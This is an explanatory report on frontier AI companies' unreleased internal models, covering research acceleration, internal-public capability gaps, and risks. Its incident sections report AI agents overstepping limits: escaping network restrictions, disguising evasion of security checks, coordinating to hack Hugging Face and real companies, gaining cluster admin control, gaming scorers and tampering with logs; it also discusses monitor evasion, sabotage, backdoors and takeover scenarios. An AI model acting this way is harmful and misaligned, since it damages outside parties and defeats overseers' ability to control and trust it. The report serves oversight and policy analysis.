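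The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, without AI help Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of 1.9 times. Most of the help came from models assisting researchers, and little from models doing research alone. METR also thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. This fits what Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview in April. After interviewing the people involved, it credited the gains it could identify to human research.

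Some of the staff quoted by METR had other explanations. Two of the 11 researchers mentioned hiring, which one ranked as the top cause and the other among the top two, according to *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong (dprkay, 2026). A third preferred an explanation other than AI, which Anthropic redacted. These remarks don't refute the 80% estimate, but readers can't check the estimate against them.

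The staff surveys are the most striking evidence but probably the least useful. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, users of Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain. METR called the answers very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into them and because a gain in one person's productivity doesn't mean an equal gain for the company. For example, a researcher who gets her code 12 times sooner may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to run.

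METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in May about a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic for basic details about one of these surveys, such as the question's wording and how long people took to answer. The reported gain rose from fourfold to twelvefold within the year, and without those details it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from better models and how much from enthusiasm.

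The redactions are the biggest weakness of the published assessment. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could still disclose what kinds of data it had seen and whether a finding depended on the missing parts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious argument, because explaining the speed-up publicly could help other companies achieve it too. But the redactions leave the public to trust METR's judgement, as METR acknowledged.

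METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would slow Anthropic over the next 12 months, but its view of those limits had changed several times during the work, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but nobody outside can confirm it.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including its standing against its safety policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). There is some reason for caution, because METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

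### Why the unreleased models raised the estimate

Shortly before METR's report, Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. Anthropic calculates this figure by fitting one straight line to the index scores before a break point and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Their scores fall near the end of the second line, where a few extra points change its slope most.

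dprkay gives the recent trend as 29 AECI points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. At a ratio of 1.7, the gain over the past year would be about 26 points, only 3 fewer. A moderate lead of internal over public models is enough to produce that difference. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 1.7, so the two estimates do not conflict.

The chart may be biased toward showing acceleration. It dates internal models by when most employees could use them. If the line before October 2025 is based mainly on released models, dated by their release, then a lead that had always existed would appear only in the recent data and look like acceleration. Apart from one model from 2022, the unreleased models named in press accounts all come from the past six months. The bias would probably explain only part of a near-doubling, but it is a reason to give little weight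 to the difference between 1.7 and 1.9.

The shape of the trend is also uncertain. thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and the pace otherwise stayed the same. A step would be natural because Mythos is larger than the Opus models, but a step alone is hard to defend once the internal models are included. dprkay, who redrew METR's chart with Claude's help, found that a step combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. Starting the faster trend ten weeks after staff got Mythos Preview gives 1.69. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached double.

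Regulators need to distinguish a one-time jump in capability from faster progress. After a one-time jump, the gap between internal and public models shrinks again once the public gets a model of the new size. If progress is faster, each week between staff access and release adds more to the gap than it did before.

### What a lead of five points means in months

Brinton used METR's chart to estimate the gap in *If it's not safe for the public*, which argues that companies should do their research only with models they have released. He compared Anthropic's best internal and best public models day by day from late February, when staff got the early Mythos Preview, to late September, when they got Model 4. The average gap was about 5 AECI points, or 5.4 after allowing for a period in which Anthropic rolled back Fable.

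Other readings of the index suggest that an average gap of 5 points is plausible but doesn't describe a typical month well. The gap rises abruptly when staff get a new model and falls when the public gets one. Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above its old trend line and Opus 4.7, a weaker model that the public could use, about 1 point above it, a difference of a little under 5 points. In the summer the gap was much smaller. dprkay found Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, and suspects that each pair is two checkpoints of one underlying model. For the average to reach 5 points, the gap must have been well above 5 points at other times.

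Brinton's average also depends on his starting date, the day Mythos Preview opened a large gap between internal and public models. An average over a longer period might be lower. His choice makes sense for studying the Mythos era, but the result is not a fixed number that a legislator could write into a rule.

Dividing the lead by the index's yearly growth converts it into time. At the old rate of 15 points a year, Anthropic would have needed four months to gain the 5-point lead. At the current rate of 28.5 points a year, 1.9 times the old one, its public models need about two months to catch up, so two months is the better figure for anyone planning around a release. The smaller lead that dprkay found in the summer corresponds to about three weeks.

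Six weeks of exclusive use gave a company's staff a lead of about 1.7 points over the public at the old rate, and gives them 3.3 at the new one. A company can therefore keep the same release schedule while its employees work with models that are further and further ahead of the public's. A rule based only on the number of days would not capture this change.

All of these conversions use only Anthropic's index, the AECI. Few shared results link it to Epoch's index, the ECI, and scores on the two are not directly comparable. Five AECI points might be more or less than five ECI points, and a growth rate measured on one index may not apply to the other. The five points also can't be used to compare Anthropic's internal models with those of OpenAI or Google.

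### More computation for the same model

Staff can also run the same weights with far more computation than customers do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, according to Transformer. dprkay cites an OpenAI chart in which usage by the researcher at the 90th percentile reached $7,500 a day by mid-August, about twice the level five weeks earlier. Over 250 working days this would come to nearly $1.9 million. The real cost to OpenAI may be much lower, perhaps a tenth of that, if the chart uses customer prices.

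Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by thezvi, puts the difference between companies and the public at something like 10,000 times. He does not explain how he reached this figure, so it is best read as a guess that the difference is very large. A rich customer could in principle narrow it by paying for more use, but few outsiders have both the budget and the software to manage thousands of agents at once, and developers ration the computing power they sell.

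This part of the gap continues after a model is released. The AECI also understates what staff can do with a model if they routinely use much more computation per task than the benchmarks do. METR received data on what Anthropic spends on running agents, but readers cannot use the public version to adjust the scores for that spending.

### Evidence from other developers

OpenAI and Google have published data on how their own employees use AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this data is a better guide than benchmarks. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that models at OpenAI completed with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than influential forecasts implied. Naam attributes this to real work being messier than test problems. His article uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released anything as detailed.

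These figures show how useful internal models are in daily work, while METR measured how quickly their scores rise. Both could be right, because scores can rise at double speed on tidy tasks while performance on untidy ones improves more slowly. If so, the internal lead is real but matters less for everyday research than the index suggests. Neither set of figures measures the gap between internal and public models at OpenAI or Google.

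According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI also released data in November on its models' perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) over time. The outside assessors OpenAI admitted that month are starting with alignment and safeguards, so they may not produce a figure for its pace soon. Anthropic is thus the only developer in this comparison for which outsiders can estimate the gap in index points, and its case may not be typical.

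### What narrows the gap and what widens it

The strongest pressure to release comes from competitors. A developer that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to whoever sells the next best, and the sums at stake are growing quickly. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

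Commercial success can shorten the wait for a release, but it can also widen the capability gap between internal and public models during that wait. Revenue pays for computing power, and if the extra computing power speeds up research, the models that staff use move further ahead during any given delay.

Safety and security problems mostly delay public release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. OpenAI kept its mathematics model and GPT-6.1 Astra in-house because of how they behaved. Government requests for a limited release, as with GPT-5.6, can also delay public access. The more dangerous a model looks, the longer it is likely to remain available only to insiders, unless the company also restricts its own staff.

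Scarce computing power adds to the delay. R&D World argues that it probably influenced, alongside the security concerns, the limited release of Mythos Preview, since AI companies were short of chips and reserving capacity for their most valuable customers. A large model that is too expensive to offer to millions of people may still be worth running for a few hundred researchers.

Even after release, Fable 5 has safeguards that limit its use for developing frontier models, partly because Anthropic does not want rivals to build on it, as thezvi explains. A customer who triggers them can get an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic's own researchers use the company's models for this work, so their advantage over outsiders in AI research is probably larger than a general index shows.

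## When the model itself acts outside its instructions

A model used only inside the company that built it can still reach other people's computers. The agents that staff use often have some outside connection, if only to download software, and they may find others. An unreleased model can harm outsiders through its own actions only if it is capable enough to do damage, sometimes goes beyond or against its instructions, and has or gains access to real systems. It does not have to be hostile, since an agent that breaks into a company's database to pass a test harms the owner almost as much as a thief would.

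### METR's assessment of four companies

The broadest evidence on all three conditions is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR sorted its findings under means (what harm agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. For example, copies of a coding agent might keep running on the company's chips after their job has ended, working on something nobody assigned.

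Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). The companies also shared confidential information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which confidential facts could become public. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. Because the exercise covered each company's use of AI over a month and was not tied to a product launch, it could include models the company never meant to sell.

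METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could finish some software projects that take human experts days or weeks, if their progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. Such an agent is a threat to a poorly guarded system but would struggle to hide from people looking for it.

The findings on motive came partly from incidents that companies privately reported to METR and partly from cheating in METR's own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

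The most reassuring finding about models' opportunity to misbehave was that the strongest models still had to reason in words to do difficult work, so a monitor that reads those words has a good chance of catching a harmful plan. The companies' monitors varied in quality but had caught many instances of bad behaviour. A METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher could plan in private. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes, they would have raised the alarm almost at once. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, but that conclusion holds only while a model's reasoning stays readable and a monitor is reading it.

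METR judged that internal agents in February and March could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months.

The terms of participation favored the companies. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they mattered to the conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not need, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. A regulator can therefore learn from the report that some monitors were poor, but not which company had them.

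METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but by 23 October it had listed no second report on its website. Its November report on Anthropic covers only that company and the pace of its research, so it is not the repeat. The only assessment across all four companies therefore predates the model behind the year's most serious incident.

### Six cases in which outsiders were affected

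OpenAI described two incidents in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic described three more in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and SC Media reported the last in *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

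| When (2026) | Model and status | Outsiders affected | How it became known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 | One organisation, and a person whose data the model viewed | Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September |
| April to July | Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, both released by late July, and an internal research model | Three organisations, and others that ran a malicious package | Anthropic searched its test records from 23 July and disclosed the cases on 30 July |
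| By about mid-May | OpenAI's unreleased long-horizon model | Participants in a public programming contest | OpenAI noticed during monitored internal use and disclosed it on 20 July |
| July | OpenAI research model never meant for release, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face and users of several other services | Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July |

The contest case did the least damage but came closest to ordinary staff use. OpenAI had designed its unreleased model known for mathematics to work alone for very long periods, and had opened it to limited internal use. During an internal evaluation, the model worked on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. Staff had told it to post the result only to Slack, but the contest's instructions told entrants to post to GitHub, a public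 site for sharing code. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on its network access, then posted the result to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they reached those restrictions, so this model's greater persistence turned a harmless conflict between two sets of instructions into a leak.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. The harm was small and fell mostly on OpenAI, which lost control of a research result. The same steps would have been far more serious if the result had been dangerous.

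In another session the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, it disguised what it was doing, while openly stating to the user and in its reasoning that it was avoiding the check. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows a whole session, because each step can look acceptable on its own. The company then replayed a small set of situations from internal use in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones had. OpenAI rated everything they missed as low in severity. In one missed case, the model explored other computers in its user's account and tried but failed to get into other employees' computers.

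### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July there was a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. OpenAI traces the behaviour behind the break-in to May, when it was training several research models. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service, and some used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how significant it was, so OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that the company failed to act on.

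By 8 July the agents had a new message board. About 1,200 of them used it between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

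Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on any task, yet they carried on for days. Some had read the test's public documentation and concluded that a right answer would not count unless they had reached it in the intended way, so they looked for material that would satisfy the scorer. OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check how the agents reached their answers, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

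The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data, and acquired credentials for the company's messaging platform. GPT-5.6 Sol, which outside partners already had, played a smaller part in which its agents copied private test data into a public dataset. The agents also got into a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four outside services that its models had used during the incident.

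Some agents refused to join in. A few wrote that the activity was unethical and left the board, and some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. But refusals did not always last. One agent wrote that it should not harm outside infrastructure and paused, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A company that tests each agent alone could easily miss this weakness.

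Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems and disclosed the breach without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security staff noticed something wrong in their own network on 19 July. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and Hugging Face said it already had. A lawyer quoted by Transformer says OpenAI may not have had a legal duty to report the breach under any of the three state AI laws.

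The incident only partly matches the rogue deployment that METR had described in May. OpenAI's staff had started the test and knew that agents were running, but they did not know what the agents were doing. The activity continued from 8 to 19 July, and by the end the agents had administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. No published evidence shows the agents surviving a determined attempt to shut them down. But OpenAI did not begin stopping the test runs until 19 July, so the incident provides little evidence of how hard a shutdown would have been earlier or later.

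OpenAI asked the independent reviewers, METR and Redwood, to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the account of how the behaviour grew during training in May and June is OpenAI's own. METR has since called for independent inquiries into root causes. These would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

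### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which a model had reached the real systems of an outside organisation. An evaluation company, Irregular, had built the tests, in which models had to break into fictional companies. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

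In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used the information it collected to enter a security firm's infrastructure. The internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. None of these intrusions needed advanced hacking, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed them.

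The models' written reasoning varied more than the outcomes. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. The internal research model worked out that its target was real and stopped, but only after breaking in. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that the newest model behaved best, but acknowledges that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

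In the earlier case, from January, the Opus 4.6 checkpoint accidentally broke the machine it was supposed to attack, which made its task impossible. It tried to abandon the task eight times but had no way to do so. It then attacked a third party's machine, gained administrator access and changed some settings. The agent could neither finish nor leave this task, which was also true of many of the unsolved problems in ExploitGym. Giving agents a way to stop would be an easy precaution, and OpenAI says it is now training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

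Anthropic agreed to an investigation by METR in September, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic said METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and that employees could share confidential information. This scope is wider than that of the OpenAI inquiry. As of 23 October, METR's list of publications did not include the results.

### Whether tests with the safeguards off count

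Most of these cases were hacking tests. The developers had asked the models to attack something and had removed safeguards that customers would face. In Anthropic's cases, someone had also left a connection open by mistake. A sceptic could reasonably say that these cases reveal little about an agent doing routine work, such as tidying up code for an employee.

Some of OpenAI's figures support the sceptic. After the incident, the company found that the rate at which its model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. OpenAI was already monitoring agents' reasoning in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, though it has improved its monitoring with hindsight. Anthropic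 says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what happened in its tests. Even an employee of Hugging Face, which was affected by the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

But models have to be tested before release. Developers remove safeguards in these tests to measure what the underlying model can do, which they need to know before deciding who should get it. During this testing, the company knows the least about the model and restrains it the least. Hugging Face's customers had no reason to care whether OpenAI classed the activity as a test or as work.

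Misconfiguration is also a poor description of the OpenAI case. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. The company found that unauthorised messaging and attempts to probe its infrastructure had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model. Training had reinforced some of this behaviour, so the test exposed an existing tendency.

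Anthropic's explanation has moved in the same direction. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blamed operational security but also motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, points out that it had told Congress that misconfiguration best explained the incidents and later backed away from that claim. Testing by the UK AI Security Institute also weakens the original explanation, because the institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions online.

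The rest of the objection concerns frequency. OpenAI's long-horizon model misbehaved during real internal use, under supervision, so the problem also occurs outside hacking tests. But OpenAI published only examples, not a rate. Anthropic found six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That figure covers only tests and is probably an underestimate, since the January case came to light later. Even a rate that low will produce incidents at a company that runs very large numbers of agents, but nobody outside the companies can say what the rate is for everyday work. On this danger alone, the evidence supports regulating tests before release more strongly than regulating routine staff use.

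### A model that spoils the research it assists

A model could also do damage that is slower and harder to detect than a break-in, by corrupting the research it helps with. For example, an agent asked to write a test for deceptive behaviour could make the test slightly too easy. The next model passes, the company gives it more permissions, and no single step looks like an incident. Testing that model just before release might not reveal the problem if the company uses the same flawed test.

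Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, addresses this danger. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns* explains that sabotage here means a model using its legitimate access to manipulate outcomes in ways that raise long-term risk. The model might hold back effort on many small safety research tasks or tamper with a few important experiments. It might also hide flaws in code or poison the data used to train later models. Most of this would be hard to tell from ordinary error. Researchers do not know the right answer to an experiment in advance, so a slightly wrong result does not stand out.

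Anthropic found no sign that Opus 4.6 had consistent hidden goals, though it could not rule out rare misbehaviour in particular contexts. It argued in part that the model was too unreliable on complex tasks to have undermined the assessment. That argument was reasonable for Opus 4.6, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

METR (2026) reviewed the report and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the assessment was. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in actual use, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. A clean result is therefore limited evidence that the model is safe to rely on for research.

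No public case shows a model deliberately corrupting safety research to serve a goal of its own. The most suggestive is a Reuters report, cited by Transformer, that an internal OpenAI model apparently left notes for future versions of itself on how agents could escape the company's constraints. The notes would be alarming if they were part of a sustained plan, but they concern escaping controls and do not show that the model falsified any research.

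The evidence of ordinary cheating is much stronger, and cheating can also spoil research. During training at OpenAI, an agent assigned to recreate a software package copied the original and received a high reward. In the ExploitGym tests, agents tried to trick the scorer and tamper with logs. If they had succeeded unnoticed, OpenAI would have had a false measure of its model's hacking ability, which it uses to decide which safeguards the model needs.

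The lack of proven sabotage is only weak reassurance, since successful sabotage would be hard to detect, but it is not evidence that sabotage is happening. A developer could gather better evidence by having people, or a model from another company, repeat a random sample of the experiments its agents ran. This would also catch plain cheating, which they would be more likely to find than sabotage.

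## Misuse by insiders, theft, and research that speeds itself up

A model that follows every instruction can still do great harm. A few people inside the company might use it to gain power, a thief might copy it, or the company might use it to build stronger models faster than anyone can check them. Only the last has clearly begun, since developers' own figures show models doing a growing share of research work. Nobody has yet used a frontier model to seize power, so concern about that is based on argument. Concern about theft is based on visible motives and weak security, not on a confirmed theft.

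### A few people with sole access

Stix and colleagues point out that an in-house model may be open to the whole company, to selected teams, or only to a handful of leaders. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, but also the number who would notice misuse. If only leaders have access and strict non-disclosure agreements are in place, there might be almost no oversight.

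One scenario starts when an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model. They may have no plan at first, and drift from company business towards personal aims. They use the model to write persuasive material, find people's psychological weaknesses and run complicated schemes. The model does work for which corporate wrongdoers usually need subordinates, who leave paper trails and sometimes object.

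Stix and colleagues see two ways this could reach a government. In the first, officials gradually come to depend on the company's systems for advice and strategic operations, and political power shifts to whoever controls those systems, even if nobody plans it. The second is a deliberate coup, for which they draw on 2025 work on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. Coups have traditionally needed many conspirators, any of whom could refuse, but AI systems could take over much of their work.

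Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's routes to a coup assume different things:

- Military AI systems obey illegal orders, because their designers specified their behaviour badly or because someone planted a hidden loyalty in them. The armed forces must already have handed real power to such systems.
- The plotters hack automated weapons and take them over. This needs automated forces too, and a large lead in hacking.
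- The plotters develop new weapons in secret, or turn an industrial lead into a military one. This needs factories and time as well as a good model.

In each case the plotters also have to paralyse the defenders before anyone can organise resistance. The wider scenario assumes that AI outperforms the best human experts at persuasion, military command and cyber operations, that a small group controls it, and that the government doesn't know what the AI can do.

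These conditions do not hold today. METR found in early 2026 that agents were still much worse at strategic judgement and stealth than at programming. But hidden loyalties deserve early attention, because someone would have to plant them during development and they could survive a release. Stix and colleagues mention that an employee could tamper with training data or test scores so that a backdoor passes from one generation of models to the next. Users noticed Grok 3's instruction to protect Elon Musk, but nobody outside a company could notice a backdoor in a model used only in-house.

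Misuse by a single malicious employee requires far less than a coup. Transformer describes an insider who removes a model's safety filters and directs it to carry out a large cyberattack. Models that can break into real companies already exist, and so do helpful-only versions. This kind of misuse is therefore much closer than a coup, and even a regulator who doubts the coup scenario has reason to ask who can use an unrestricted model and who reviews the logs.

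### Stealing a model that nobody can buy

A model's weights are files, so anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers, without the developer's monitors or usage limits. The developer cannot take the copy back. A thief who gets a helpful-only version doesn't have to remove any refusals either.

Withholding a model closes some routes to misuse. Outsiders cannot pay to use it for an attack, and competitors cannot train a cheaper model on its answers. But the weights stay on the company's servers, within reach of the staff and AI agents that use them. Withholding the model may also strengthen the motive for theft, because criminals or foreign governments that want its abilities can't buy access.

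*The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, calls internal models a serious and overlooked vulnerability because they are the first to develop abilities in areas such as hacking and bioweapon design. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* says China has two motives, theft and sabotage. Stix and colleagues leave espionage out of their main scenarios but list what an intruder might take, including the model's architecture and training methods. An intruder could also leave the weights in place and secretly run jobs on the company's chips. Security that only watches for very large files leaving the network would miss this.

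The available evidence suggests that the companies' security is weak. Transformer calls their cybersecurity "lacking, to put it mildly", and raises the possibility that an insider could use a well-behaved model to pass its own weights to a foreign government. In the July incident at OpenAI, the company's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster before its security staff noticed anything wrong. The comparison with theft is imperfect because an outside thief would first have to get in, but a disloyal employee would start from inside, as the agents did.

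Stix and colleagues note that by early 2025, 20 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to invest in protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights". That promise sets no minimum standard for security. A security duty that began at release would never apply to a model the company didn't release.

Someone who steals a model that is good at AI research also gets help building the next one, so theft becomes more valuable as models contribute more to research.

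### How a model helps to build its successor

Stix and colleagues describe the use of internal models in research as a self-reinforcing loop:

1. A company has a model that can do part of the work of AI research, such as preparing data or writing training code.
2. Its researchers use the model alongside their own work.
3. Together they produce a more capable model sooner than the researchers would have alone.
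4. The company gives the new model the old one's research tasks, and some that the old one could not do.
5. The cycle repeats, with models doing a larger share of the work and people a smaller one.

Customers have no part in this loop, so it can go round several times before a release.

Checks can fall behind even if everyone involved has good intentions. The company has a reason to replace its research model as soon as a better one exists, which leaves less time to test each version. If earlier models wrote most of the training code, fewer employees will fully understand how the latest model was built.

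Stix and colleagues also describe a worse version, in which the company gives a model the broad goal of improving AI research. The model first cuts training costs to a third, and its developers reward it with more resources and autonomy. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal delays and people who want to change its goal. Each time it covertly gets around one of these obstacles, its research goes better and training reinforces the habit, until it seeks power for its own sake. This version does require a disobedient model, as does the sabotage discussed earlier. It also assumes that developers keep missing the evasions they reward, though the loop would give them less time to notice.

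### What a four-month delay hides

When a company releases a model four months after its staff got access to it, outsiders see the company's abilities as they were four months earlier. If research moves at three times its normal pace during that time, they miss what would normally be a year of progress instead of four months.

Stix and colleagues give a similar example using algorithmic efficiency. They start from an estimate that efficiency triples each year, so a developer needs a third of the computation to reach the same level of ability a year later. They then suppose that an internal model raises the yearly gain from 3 times to 9 times. This would double the pace of progress, because gains compound and two ordinary years also give 3 × 3 = 9. Tripling the pace would require a 27-fold gain in a year.

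| Pace of research | Efficiency gain in a year | Normal months of progress in a four-month delay | Efficiency gain in those four months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 3 times | 4 | 1.4 times |
| Twice normal | 9 times | 8 | 2.1 times |
| Three times normal | 27 times | 12 | 3 times |

METR's estimate for Anthropic, about double the earlier pace, is close to the middle row, although METR measured benchmark scores rather than efficiency. At three times the normal pace, a company would have to release its model within about 40 days to hide no more than four months of normal progress. The table assumes a steady pace, so outsiders would miss more if research sped up during the delay.

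### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Economists have tried to work out when such a loop would keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI is enough to speed up progress in AI without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In their simplest version, this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than one:

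*return to research × research effort gained per unit of AI capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1*

They put the first quantity at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at 6.5, the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when algorithms become about 2.7 times (the base of natural logarithms) as efficient. The second is nearly unknown, so they calculate how large it would have to be, which is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15.

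For research to keep speeding itself up, a model one ECI point better than the last would have to raise research effort by about 15%. That would make algorithms about 15% better than they would otherwise have been, which is worth roughly one more ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

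Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity actually rises by about 9% for each point a model's score increases. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain for engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, while 15% a point would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

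The fourfold figure is probably too high, as the paper acknowledges, and it measures only people's productivity, while research also needs chips. By one estimate the paper cites, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that share also reflects how much their work contributes to research, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point. Respondents to Anthropic's later Slack polls reported a twelvefold gain, but this may not meet the threshold either, because they were describing a newer model and the gain may be spread over more points. METR also considered their answers very weak evidence.

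A higher estimate of algorithmic progress pushes the result the opposite way. The paper lists yearly figures from 1.5-fold, for small models, to 10-fold. With 10-fold progress and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research effort has probably also grown faster recently, because companies run many more agents, which would raise the threshold again. "Not yet" is a reasonable best guess, but the margin is too thin to rely on. The lead author and another author work at METR, which also helped fund the paper, so the paper is not fully independent of METR's work on Anthropic.

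The loop seems to be getting stronger. In a test of research decisions cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding has risen a hundredfold, which suggests that the company finds its agents much more useful than before. Cunningham and colleagues expect each unit of capability to add more to research than it used to, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current figure.

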